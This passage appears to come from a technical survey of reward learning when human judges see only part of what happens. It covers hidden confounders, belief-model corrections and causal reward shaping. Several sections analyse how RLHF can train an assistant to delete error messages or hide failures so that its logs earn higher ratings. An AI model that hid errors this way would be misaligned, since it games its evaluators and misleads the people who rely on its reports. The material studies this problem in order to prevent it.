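Lang and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that chose according to the assumed probabilities, fitted a reward model to its choices, and calculated the best policy for the learned reward. They kept the chance of success at 50% and varied r and the judge's belief. In the CUDA example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the simulation agreed with the formula except in four cases, where the assistant used the long log although the formula predicted it would stop.

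The paper does not explain the four exceptions. One likely cause is that the theory lets the learner give any score to any trajectory, while the simulated learner had to give each state a fixed reward and add the rewards up. Fixed state rewards can reproduce the judge's expected returns exactly in the CUDA example. They can't in the NumPy example, because a visible failure should look 1 point worse than stopping if it happens before Python is in place and 1 + 5p_D points worse if it happens afterwards, but both failures are the same state. A compromise between these numbers would make attempting the installation look less risky than it should, which fits the direction of the four errors.

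### Luck, and good policies that look bad

The same incentives apply to events outside the agent's control. In another of the paper's examples, an agent starts by chance in state A or state B, which look the same to the judge. From A, it can go straight to the final state or pass through B first. Suppose starting in A loses 10 points and each visit to B earns 2. From A, passing through B is better, with a total of −8 instead of −10. But only an agent that started in A can take this path, so taking it reveals the bad start. The direct path looks the same as a start in B, and a judge who considers both starts equally likely expects −4. The agent therefore takes the direct path, giving up 2 points to hide its bad luck. If starting in A earned 10 points and visiting B lost 2, the agent would pass through B, giving up 2 points to reveal its good luck.

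The judge's error about a policy is not enough to determine whether that policy is optimal. Suppose options A and B look the same to the judge, and so do C and D. A is the best of the four and B is a disaster, so the judge, who cannot tell them apart, will avoid both. RLHF may then select C, which is better than it looks because the judge confuses it with the slightly worse D. An audit would show that the judge underestimates C, even though A is better. Conversely, an optimal policy can look better than it is.

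### Whether a wiser judge would prevent the problem

If an assistant always hid its failures, a sensible judge might learn that an empty log means trouble. Lang and colleagues prove a version of this claim. J_obs equals J for every policy if the judge knows exactly which policy produced each trajectory, knows how the environment works, and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Such a judge can still be wrong about individual trajectories, but the errors cancel on average. Suppose the judge knows that 10% of an assistant's silent logs come from runs with a hidden failure. The judge then expects a return of 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4 from every silent log. This overestimates the return of each hidden failure by 5.4 points and underestimates that of each honest stop by 0.6 points. Honest stops are nine times as common, so the errors balance.

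However, a judge who knew this much could calculate the policy's value without watching it. Real judges don't know this much, and training also keeps changing the policy. Suppose people rate the assistant just described, and their belief about silent logs is exactly right. The reward model learns to score a silent log at 0.4 and a visible failure at −4, and training on those scores produces an assistant that hides every failure. The judges' belief was correct for the assistant they rated, but the reward model based on it is wrong for the new one. New comparisons would help only if the judges realised that the assistant had changed, and the error messages it deletes are the best evidence of that change.

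Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider programs that answer questions about things their developers cannot observe. They prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the program's behaviour is certain to produce an honest one, even if every rating in training is correct. A program can learn either to report what it believes or to predict which answers its evaluators would accept. Both strategies give the same answers whenever the evaluators are right, so the feedback cannot distinguish them.

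An honest program and one that imitates its evaluators may give the same answers during training and different ones later. Suppose a program answers questions about the weather, and its evaluators rely on a wind gauge that works throughout training. If the gauge later jams at zero, an honest program that knows this will estimate the wind from other evidence, while one that imitates its evaluators will report no wind. The theorem shows that training can produce the imitating program, but not how often this happens.

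Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a simplification, since people think about a few features that matter to them and don't give a probability to every possible trajectory of a complicated system. Li and colleagues object that belief models written by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to correct for the judge's beliefs, but it matters less for Theorem 4.5, which holds for any beliefs.

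*RLHS* (2025) concerns users who mispredict how an AI system's advice will affect them later, whereas Lang and colleagues' model includes only what happens during the interaction.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

An assistant may also hide information even when it isn't trying to get good ratings. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this in assistance games, where a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward but only the person knows the reward function, so the assistant has to learn what the person wants. Each may see only part of the situation.

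An assistant that shares the person's reward can lose its incentive to hide errors. In one example, an installation succeeds half the time, and logging is off unless the assistant turns it on. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so the person does nothing and earns zero. With a log, the person runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant reveals its errors because it benefits from the person's good decisions, not their opinion of its work.

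Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if the assistant could have taken another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but with a more informative signal to the person. One signal is more informative than another if a person could reproduce the second from the first, for example by deleting part of it or adding noise, but not the reverse. A full list is more informative than the same list with entries missing. The definition excludes cases where the assistant has to choose between informing the person and getting the work done.

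If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, the best result never requires interference, but it can require it when the assistant has private information. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. The assistant cannot send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that the person picks a version that works even if they take the list at face value.

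The assistant would not need to remove any versions if it could tell the person which ones work. Emmons and colleagues prove that free and unlimited communication from the assistant always makes this kind of interference unnecessary. They expect interference to remain relevant in practice because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

How much the person learns from the shortened list also depends on whether they know the assistant's policy. If they know that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn which ones are compatible, but if they don't know why versions are missing, they lose information. Emmons and colleagues therefore give another definition of interference, which compares whole policies instead of single actions, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense. They avoid the word "deception"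 because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, although interference may leave them less certain.

That defence is weaker when the assistant hides information to learn what the person wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers. They care a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about its brand of ordinary processor. Both computers have ordinary processors, but the assistant can make one appear to have graphics processors. The assistant then learns the strong preference from the person's choice, which helps it choose well for them later. The false display might lose the person 1 point now, but a correct choice later is worth 10.

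A person who believed the display would have a false belief, which looks a lot like deception by the definition that Lang and colleagues use. The assistant could avoid this by asking questions. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is unnecessary if both sides can communicate freely, but they note that constant questions would be a burden when an assistant makes many decisions.

### Hiding information from someone who makes mistakes

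Interference can also help when neither side has private information, if the person chooses imperfectly. Suppose a person chooses between two options for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 point or 7. The assistant can show a full manual, which identifies the better option and its value, or a summary, which identifies only the better option. With the summary, the person expects the better option to be worth 4 points.

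The person follows the logistic choice model, so they make more mistakes when the difference looks small. With the summary, they choose wrongly about 2% of the time and earn 3.93 points on average. With the manual, they almost never choose wrongly when 7 points are at stake, but they do so 27% of the time when only 1 point is at stake. Their average is 3.86 points. The person earns more with the summary because it makes the less important decisions look more important than they are.

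Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation does not include the manual's length. The result comes entirely from the choice model, and it reverses for a less reliable person. If the difference in value affected the person's choices only 0.3 times as strongly, they would earn 3.41 points with the manual and 3.07 with the summary. The example shows that less information can help, but a developer would need to know how real users make mistakes before relying on it.

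A simulation combined private information with imperfect choice. Each of five products had two qualities with random values between 0 and 1, and its worth was their sum. The simulated person saw one quality of each product, and the assistant saw the other quality of some of them. The assistant hid a fixed number of products, and the person chose from the rest. In 30,000 trials per setting, when the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was worth hiding, but only up to a point, because the person couldn't use what they knew about a hidden product. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product.

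Removing lines from a log or list can therefore help or mislead a user, who may be unable to tell which has happened. Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems should disclose when they withhold information and let users override that decision. In the CUDA example, the assistant could note that it had left out some versions and offer to show them all.

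## Theory of correcting for what the person believes

If a learner knows what the judge believed happened, it can apply the judge's feedback to those events instead of the real ones. Suppose the judge praises the robot hand in front of the ball because the hand seems to be holding it. A learner that knows this can treat the praise as evidence that holding the ball is good, not that blocking the camera is good. Lang and colleagues asked how much a learner could infer this way with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the judge's beliefs. In some tasks, it could infer everything that matters for choosing a policy. In others, the feedback also fits wrong return functions whose best policies are much worse.

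### What a known belief leaves undecided

Suppose a task takes one step and ends in outcome X or outcome Y, which look the same to the judge, who thinks they are equally likely. The judge expects 2 points whether X is worth 3 and Y is worth 1, or X is worth 1 and Y is worth 3. In both cases, the judge would choose the unclear outcome 88% of the time over a third outcome that is clearly visible and worth nothing. The learner can work out that X and Y are worth 2 points on average, but not which is better.

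More comparisons of the same kind would only measure the 88% more precisely. The learner would still have one equation, (X + Y)/2 = 2, with two unknowns.

Now suppose the judge sometimes gets a different view, which leaves them 80% sure that the outcome was X. If X is worth 3 points, this view has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and the judge prefers it to the first view 65% of the time. If X is worth 1 point, the view's expected value is 1.4, and the judge prefers it only 35% of the time. The difference in expected value between the two views is always 0.3 times the difference in value between X and Y, so the learner can divide the first difference by 0.3 to find how much better X is than Y.

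The ambiguity is the set of changes to the return function that would leave all of the judge's feedback unchanged. A change has this effect if it averages to zero under every belief the judge might form. With only the first view, moving 2 points from X to Y is such a change. Some reward function must also be able to produce the change. This condition matters in longer tasks, where the same state appears in many trajectories, so changing its reward affects all of them.

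The matrix B has a row for each observation the judge might make and a column for each trajectory. Each row lists the probabilities the judge gives to the trajectories after that observation. Multiplying B by the return function G gives the return the judge expects after each observation. The kernel of B, ker B, contains the changes to G that B turns into zero. Another operation, Γ, adds up the rewards of the states in each trajectory, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward function could produce. The ambiguity is the intersection ker B ∩ im Γ.

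Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues states that a return function G̃ produces the same choice probabilities as the true one if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant. The reason is that two return functions produce the same choices exactly when the returns they lead the judge to expect differ only by a constant. The constant c doesn't affect which policy is best, but G′ can, unlike the changes that potential-based shaping makes.

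Random noise in what the judge sees can be easier to correct than a consistent blind spot. In another of the paper's examples, two options are worth −1 and 2 points, and the judge mistakes each for the other a third of the time. A judge who allows for this expects 0 points after seeing what looks like the worse option and 1 point after seeing what looks like the better one. This judge chooses the better option about 58% of the time. From these choices, ordinary RLHF would infer a gap of only 0.3 points between the options. A learner that knows the error rate and the judge's beliefs can recover the true gap of 3 points, even without knowing what the judge saw each time.

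### Testing the correction on the installation examples

In the NumPy example, a silent log can mean that the assistant stopped after installing Python or that it also installed NumPy successfully. The judge's feedback still determines both returns, because the same states also appear in trajectories that the judge can identify. The learner can work out the value of installing Python by comparing the judge's feedback on visible failures before and after Python is installed, and then calculate the return of stopping. Suppose the judge believes that a silent log has a 90% chance of meaning success, and so rates it 4.5 points above the true return of stopping. A success with a silent log must then be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

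The CUDA example has no such solution. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Both kinds of success are really worth 11 points. But if the judge thinks they are equally likely, the feedback fits just as well if a success is worth 1 point when the assistant would have logged errors and 21 when it would have hidden them. If the installation succeeds half the time, hiding errors would then appear to be worth 8 points on average and logging them −1.5. A learner with a perfect model of the judge could still conclude that it should hide errors.

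Lang and colleagues tested the correction by changing how the learner predicts choices. An ordinary reward model predicts them from the returns of the two trajectories, while the corrected one uses the returns that the judge would expect after seeing the logs. The rest of the training was the same. The researchers ran four tests in which ordinary RLHF chooses a bad policy:

| Example | Chance of success | Judge's belief | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected RLHF | Best policy |
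|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust | Long log | Default log | Default log |

The correction led to the best policy in three of the four tests. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second row to luck, since the feedback there was still ambiguous. The margins between policies may explain why the correction failed in the first row but not the second. In the first row, logging errors is only half a point better than hiding them, so a small mistake in dividing the value between the two kinds of success is enough to reverse the order. In the second row, stopping after the drivers is at least 3.5 points better than attempting the CUDA installation, whether errors are logged or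 hidden.

These tests were very favourable to the method. The judge was a program, and the researchers gave the learner the judge's exact beliefs and trained it on exact choice probabilities instead of a sample of choices. In each test, all ten training runs produced the same policy. The results confirm that the correction works when its assumptions hold and no harmful ambiguity remains, roughly as the theorem predicts.

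When ambiguity remains, the correction can lead to a worse choice. Suppose two options look the same to the judge and are each worth 1 point, while a third is visibly different and worth 2. Ordinary RLHF scores the first two at 1 point each and correctly chooses the third. A learner corrected for the judge's belief that the first two are equally likely could instead score them at 4 and −2, which fits the feedback equally well, and choose the first. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learning methods that act cautiously when several return functions fit the feedback, but they do not provide one.

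### When the assumed belief is slightly wrong

Nobody knows a real judge's beliefs exactly. In the one-step example, suppose the judge is 80% sure of X after the second view. A learner that assumed 70% would infer a gap of 3 points instead of 2, but would still rank X first. If the judge were only 51% sure and the learner assumed 49%, it would wrongly infer that Y is 2 points better than X. How large an error the learner can tolerate depends on how much the judge's beliefs vary between views.

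Theorem 5.4 is a general result about such errors. It assumes that there is no ambiguity and that the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, with a size of at most ρ. It also assumes that the learner chooses the return function that, under the assumed beliefs, comes closest to the expected returns the judge really has. The error in the inferred return function is then limited by

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

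where ‖G‖ is the length of the list of returns, treated as a vector. Q depends on the judge's true beliefs and the structure of the task, and becomes very large when different return functions lead to nearly the same expected returns. The same limit applies to the error in any policy's value, so the policy that looks best after the correction can be worse than the truly best one by at most twice this amount.

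The theorem guarantees that the harm shrinks to zero as the belief model improves, but its numerical bound can be too loose to be useful. In the one-step example with the 80% view, the theorem applies only to errors of up to about 1.4 percentage points in that belief. If the learner assumes 79%, the theorem bounds the error in the returns at about 92, while the actual error is less than 0.05. The theorem also doesn't help in the CUDA example, where even a perfect belief model is not enough because of the ambiguity.

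### Beliefs about features

The table B would be impossibly large for any realistic task. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré replace it with beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. Each trajectory has some amount of each feature, and its return is the sum of these amounts, each weighted by how much the person values that feature. The person estimates the amounts from what they see and rates the trajectory by the same weighted sum, using their estimates.

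In one example, a program has to write stories for a child called Alice, who cares about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories:

| Story | Features Alice notices | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit of rule-breaking, 1 of moral lessons | −3 |
| 2 | 1 unit of non-linear storytelling, 1 of moral lessons | 1 |
| 3 | 1 unit of scariness, 1 of moral lessons | 0 |
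| 4 | 3 units of non-linear storytelling, 2 of moral lessons | 4 |

If n is the value Alice gives non-linear storytelling and m is the value she gives moral lessons, the second story gives n + m = 1 and the fourth gives 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1. The other two ratings then give values of −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict how Alice would rate any new story, if these are the only features she cares about.

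The paper calls a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the return function. This is the case whenever the features of every possible trajectory can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature combinations the person believes they have seen. Prior knowledge about the person's values can resolve remaining ambiguity. For example, if the developers knew that every child values scariness and moral lessons equally but in opposite directions, they would not need Alice's rating of the third story.

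Completeness doesn't require the person to be right about everything. In another example, a person rates blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If they never notice a flaw in any block, their ratings contain no information about how much they dislike flaws, and the learner could infer that flaws are good. Adding one block in which they notice the flaw solves the problem, even though they still miss the other one. But the learner has to know which flaw they noticed and which they missed.

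The main theory assumes that people give numerical ratings, and comparisons can reveal less. Suppose Alice only compared the four stories. Her choices would stay the same if every rating were 1 point higher, but the solution would change to n = 1 and m = 1, which would imply that she likes moral lessons rather than dislikes them. This kind of problem does not arise if the features of every trajectory and every observation add up to the same total, as when the features are the states visited in fixed-length tasks without discounting.

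### Building a belief model from an AI model

Developers do not have a list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré define a weaker requirement called covering. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and judged values that the other can produce. A model that covers the person's real one may leave more ambiguity, but if it is also complete, any values it assigns that fit the feedback will yield the true return function, even if its features are very different from the person's.

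The example is a simplified version of the robot hand. A hand and a button are on a two-by-two grid, and the judge watches from below, so they can't tell a scene from its top-to-bottom mirror image. Suppose the learner's model treats each arrangement of the hand and button as a separate feature. If the model specifies only that the reward comes from pressing the button, pressing could still be worth more in one scene than in its mirror image, so ambiguity remains. Adding the assumption that pressing is worth the same in both scenes removes the ambiguity. This second model covers a judge who thinks only about the hand's position relative to the button, even though the model's features are more detailed than the judge's.

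For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose to use foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data, such as language models. Research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable patterns inside such models, suggests that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of a model's internal activations. If a weighted sum could translate the activations into the person's features, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened, the activations would form a covering model. The method would then work as follows:

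1. A foundation model reads what the judge saw, and its activations stand in for the judge's beliefs.
2. The developers fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum matches the judge's ratings.
3. A foundation model reads the whole trajectory, and the same weights turn its activations into an estimate of the true return.

The difficult part is making the activations in the first step match what the judge believes. If the judge's only problem is missing information, the same model can be used in both steps, as long as in the first step it is given only what the judge saw. This is ordinary RLHF except that the reward model gets no more information than the judge while it learns from their feedback. For example, a reward model trained on videos of the robot hand might learn that holding a ball is good, and then detect from the full state that the hand is empty.

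Correcting for what the judge believes is harder if the judge sees everything but misses something the model would detect, such as the flaw in the code. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. None of these is sure to work. A model can write what a mistaken person would write while its activations still represent the truth, and an earlier version may miss different things than a person does. The judge also has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes, because otherwise the ratings would contain no information about it.

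The paper gives theory and worked examples but no experiments. It recommends starting with simulated people whose features and beliefs the researchers know, so they can calculate the ambiguity and check the predictions. It describes the assumption that a model can be made to represent a person's beliefs as the weakest part of the proposal.

### Values and biases that fit the same behaviour

The one-step example shows why learning the judge's beliefs from the same feedback, instead of specifying them, can fail. Suppose the judge expects 2.6 points after the second view. They might value X at 3 and Y at 1 and be 80% sure of X, or value X at 1 and Y at 3 and be 80% sure of Y. Both explanations fit equally well, and repeating the comparison cannot separate them.

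*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases. Even complete information about what the person would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

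For example, three descriptions fit any person's behaviour perfectly:

- The person values nothing and has a planner that always produces this behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and chooses perfectly.
- The person values not doing what they do, and always makes the worst possible choice.

A program that picked the wrong description could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, without any knowledge of the true reward function, no policy is safe. For every policy there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

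Preferring the simplest explanation probably wouldn't identify what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running such a program produces the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three descriptions above are close to this minimum, because each adds only a brief instruction to a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of human values and biases would probably be longer. It would also be about as long as its exact opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of everything but plans as if aiming for the opposite of what they want, because this adds only two minus signs to the program.

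This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusion holds for reasonable languages, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition. Still, choosing a language because it favours the right answer requires already knowing that answer.

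Comparisons are also a kind of behaviour, so the same problem applies to them. In the choice model, reversing the sign of both the judge's reliability β and all the returns leaves every choice probability unchanged. Researchers avoid this by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they think is better. This assumption is very reasonable, but no number of comparisons could confirm it.

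Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake and not just what people do. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must already share many such assumptions. Some researchers have assumed a particular bias, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and inferred its strength together with the person's preferences. Behaviour in different situations can then rule out many explanations that would otherwise fit.

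The result is a strong objection to the claim that a program could learn human values from behaviour without being told anything about how people make mistakes. It is a weaker objection to correcting for beliefs, because ordinary RLHF also makes an assumption about beliefs, namely that the judge knows what happened. Developers can often make a better assumption, because they know which camera the judge was watching and can ask what the judge thinks happened. They still have to assume that the judge answers sincerely, but that is easier to defend than assuming the judge could see behind the robot hand.

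### Inferring the reward and the believed dynamics together

A person can also see everything and still be wrong about how the environment works, for example by thinking stable ground is slippery. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) presents a method for inferring both the person's reward function and their beliefs about what a robot's actions will do. It starts with a range of possible rewards and beliefs and uses the person's ratings of the robot's behaviour to work out which combinations are likely.

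Ratings can sometimes separate how bad a person thinks an outcome is from how likely they think it is. In a simplified example, a person gives a score of −3 to a route that passes a hole. They may assign falling in a penalty of 10 points and believe the robot has a 30% chance of slipping, or assign a penalty of 30 points and believe the chance is 10%. Ratings of similar routes can't distinguish these explanations. But if the person also gives −10 to a route that leads straight into the hole, the penalty must be 10 and the believed chance of slipping 30%. A program that knows the ground is stable can then keep the penalty of 10, replace the 30% with zero, and take the route past the hole.

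The calculation assumes that the person's rating equals the return they expect. Somebody who dislikes walking near edges might give the same two ratings without fear of slipping. The program could test for this with a route along an edge that has no hole beside it, but only if it treats a dislike of edges as a possible explanation.

Gong and Zhang tested their method in a simulation and with people misled by the robot's appearance about what it could do. They report that it recovered the preferences behind the ratings, while methods that assumed correct beliefs could completely misinterpret the ratings. Their method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by assuming a fixed relationship between ratings, rewards and beliefs, so its success with one kind of mistake doesn't show that it would work for mistakes its designers had not anticipated.

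## Simulation experiments on rewards learned from data with hidden causes

To correct for what a person believed, a learner needs a model of what the person saw, which records of past decisions rarely include. Li and colleagues (2025) developed a method for automatic reward shaping that doesn't need this model. They start with records from a demonstrator, a person or program that has already done the task and could see something the learner can't. From these records, they calculate the highest value each state could have, whatever the hidden facts were. The learner then practises the task, using these values as the potentials for shaping its reward.

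### A robot that cannot see how to regain its balance

In the main example, a robot walks along a hallway to a goal ten places away and earns 1 point for each place it moves forward. It is either stable or unstable, and it can take a small step or a big one. If it is stable, a small step moves it forward and keeps it stable, while a big step makes it unstable without moving it forward. If it is unstable, the step size that works is random. The right size moves it forward and makes it stable again, while the wrong size loses 1 point and leaves it unstable.

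The demonstrators can see which step size will work, but the learner can't, so its best policy is to become stable and then take only small steps. The paper gives the starting position a value of 5.0 if the robot is unstable and 5.5 if it is stable. With these values as potentials, shaping would add 0.5 points to the robot's reward for regaining its balance.

A skilled demonstrator always picks the right size, so being unstable doesn't lower its reward. Its records imply a value of 10 for both the stable and unstable states, and shaping based on them would give no reward for regaining balance. An unskilled demonstrator always picks the wrong size when unstable. Its records imply values of −23 for the unstable state and −42 for the stable one, so shaping would penalize the robot by 19 points for regaining its balance.

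### Crediting actions that the demonstrator did not take

Suppose the demonstrator took action x on a share P(x | s) of its visits to state s. For those visits, the records show what x led to. For the other visits, they show only what a different action led to. Nobody knows what x would have earned there, but it can't be more than the highest possible reward, b. The average reward from setting the action to x is therefore at most

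P(x | s) · R̃(s, x) + (1 − P(x | s)) · b

where R̃(s, x) is the average recorded reward when the demonstrator took x.

In the clinic with two drugs, doctors gave the better drug to 20% of patients, none of whom recovered. It could therefore cure at most 80% of patients, if everyone else would have recovered on it. The worse drug cured 37.5% of the other 80% of patients, so it could cure at most 0.8 × 37.5% + 20% = 50%. The true cure rates are 40% and 30%, both within these limits. The limits also rank the better drug first, unlike the raw recovery rates, but this is partly luck, because a useless drug that doctors gave to only 20% of patients would also have a limit of 80%.

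When actions affect later states, the same reasoning applies to the future. For visits on which the demonstrator did something else, the calculation assumes that x would have led to the best possible next state. The upper bound V̄ on the value of a state is then

V̄(s) = maxₓ { P(x | s) · [R̃(s, x) + average V̄(s′)] + (1 − P(x | s)) · [b + highest V̄(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state and the average is over the next states in the records. Li and colleagues call this the causal Bellman optimality equation, after the standard equation for calculating a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. They prove that no policy available to the learner can do better than V̄. If there are records from several demonstrators, each set gives a valid bound, so they use the lowest.

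| Source of the potential | Unstable | Stable | Payment for regaining balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Skilled demonstrator's records | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Unskilled demonstrator's records | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Upper bound from both sets of records | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The bounds are far above the true values but put the two states in the right order. (The paper's appendix gives them as 7.6 and 9.3, which is the same order.)

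The program that computes the bounds departs from the theorem by skipping actions that never appear in the records, whereas the theorem would give them the most optimistic value. The skilled demonstrator never takes a small step when stable, although the learner should. Skipping such an action can make the result too low to be a true upper bound. This may have happened here, because under the rules as printed, ten small steps from a stable start would earn 10 points, which is more than the bound of 9.5. It is also more than the paper's true value of 5.5. The paper does not explain this difference, but being stable is better either way.

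### Why an upper bound speeds up learning

Like any potential, a bad bound can slow learning but cannot change the optimal policy. An upper bound is preferable because, as Wiewiora showed, shaping is equivalent to starting the learner's estimates at the potential. If the estimates start too high, the learner lowers its estimate for each action that earns less than predicted, so it eventually tries everything that might be good. If they start too low, it may settle on a mediocre action and never try the best one.

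Without records, the learner can safely start its estimates only at the highest return the task allows, so it must try many poor actions before their estimates fall. The causal bound lets it start with lower estimates wherever the records rule out a high return.

Li and colleagues prove a version of this for a learning algorithm that gives rarely tried actions a bonus. Their upper limit on the algorithm's total losses contains a term for each combination of state and action. For combinations that the potential helps to rule out, this term grows with H⁵ instead of H⁶, where H is the number of steps in an attempt, so with 20 steps it is 20 times smaller. But this only improves the worst case that they can prove, and the proof requires potentials that never fall below the true values.

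### Finding a route through hidden wind

The experiments tested the method on grids in which a program has to reach a goal. The program loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 0.2 for a coin, and loses 1 for touching lava, which also ends the attempt. Wind can blow the program off course. For example, if it moves right in a wind from the north, it lands one square lower than it would without wind. The demonstrators can see the wind, but the learner can't.

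In the easy lava grid, the wind blows from the north 80% of the time. One demonstrator takes a safe route around the lava, another crosses above it but moves only when the air is still, and a third moves at random. Because the records leave out the wind, the crossing looks safe, but a learner that tries it will usually end up in the lava.

The researchers compared the causal bound with potentials taken directly from the demonstrators' recorded values. They also tested a neural network trained only on the records. The table shows the share of states in which each program had learned an optimal action:

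| Method | Empty grid | Lava, easy | Lava, hard | Lava maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Lowest recorded value | 72% | 49% | 30% | 24% |
| Average recorded value | 74% | 50% | 49% | 24% |
| Highest recorded value | 73% | 52% | 59% | 33% |
| Neural network, records only | 79% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Causal upper bound | 76% | 70% | 81% | 90% |

The bound made no real difference in the empty grid, where there is no lava and the air is still 60% of the time. It helped most in the maze, which has three coins. The learner has a good chance of reaching one of them, but only a program that can see the wind can safely collect the other two.

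The unshaped learner's failure is weak evidence for shaping. Its algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts with estimates much too high for these tasks, so the researchers expected it to do badly. The other potentials are a fairer comparison, though each result averages only three training runs.

### Robots with missing sensors

In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) extended the method to simulated robots that move continuously. Any exact movement of a joint then has a probability of zero, so they used probability densities instead and trained neural networks to estimate the bound. Instead of taking the maximum in the equation, they averaged over the demonstrators' actions, and they considered only next states near the current one. With these shortcuts, the result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

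The guarantee about optimal policies may not hold exactly either. The paper lists a discount factor of 0.99 for the task but 1 for the shaping term. If the researchers used those settings, the added rewards don't fully cancel, and the robot keeps a small bonus for reaching states with a high potential.

The researchers created the confounding by deleting sensor readings. The demonstrators had all the readings, but the learner and its copy of the records lacked one or more of them. There were 18 such settings across six tasks, including hopping on one leg, running, and opening a door with a robot hand. The learner was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous movement. The researchers compared it with and without shaping, and also tested a version with a memory of past observations. These are some of the scores:

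| Task and missing reading | No shaping | Causal shaping | Memory, no shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,762 | 2,432 |
| Hopper, all four angles | 304 | 305 | 460 |
| Hopper, four readings of how its body is turning | 372 | 1,442 | 3,468 |
| Two-legged runner, angle of its front tip | 2,013 | 2,055 | 7,957 |
| Walker, forward speed | 3,640 | 4,295 | 1,105 |
| Four-legged robot, one reading of how its torso is turning | 3,750 | 2,963 | 1,225 |

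A hopper with all its sensors scores about 3,500. Relative to the unshaped learner, causal shaping had a mean score of 1.29 and a median of 1.09. Excluding one setting, the hopper without its four turning readings, lowers the mean to 1.14. Shaping with values from CQL, a cautious method that learns from records and ignores confounding, gave a mean of 0.85.

Memory had the highest mean, 1.93, but a median of only 0.89. It worked very well on the hopper without turning readings, probably because a program can estimate how fast a joint is turning from its last few positions. On the walker and the four-legged robot it did much worse than no shaping. Causal shaping was more dependable, but its advantage was often small compared with the variation between training runs. For example, on the hopper without its thigh angle, the standard deviation was 836 with shaping and 1,123 with no shaping.

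These scores are the best each learner reached during training. On the door task, the learner with causal shaping peaked at 1,725 and the unshaped learner at 1,472, but by the end of training the shaped learner scored 1,289 and the unshaped one 71. The researchers also chose the strength of the shaping separately for each task, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best.

### Learning Atari games from a player who sees more

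Optimism is dangerous for a learner that must choose a policy from recorded data alone, because it cannot try actions and correct its overestimates. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) therefore use a lower bound on each action's value instead of an upper bound. When the demonstrator took a different action from the one being evaluated, they assume that the evaluated action would have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst possible state. Their program then picks the action with the highest lower bound.

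For the clinic, this calculation gives a guaranteed recovery rate of 0% for the better drug and 0.8 × 37.5% = 30% for the worse one. A cautious program would therefore choose the worse drug and get the guaranteed 30%, although the better drug would give 40%.

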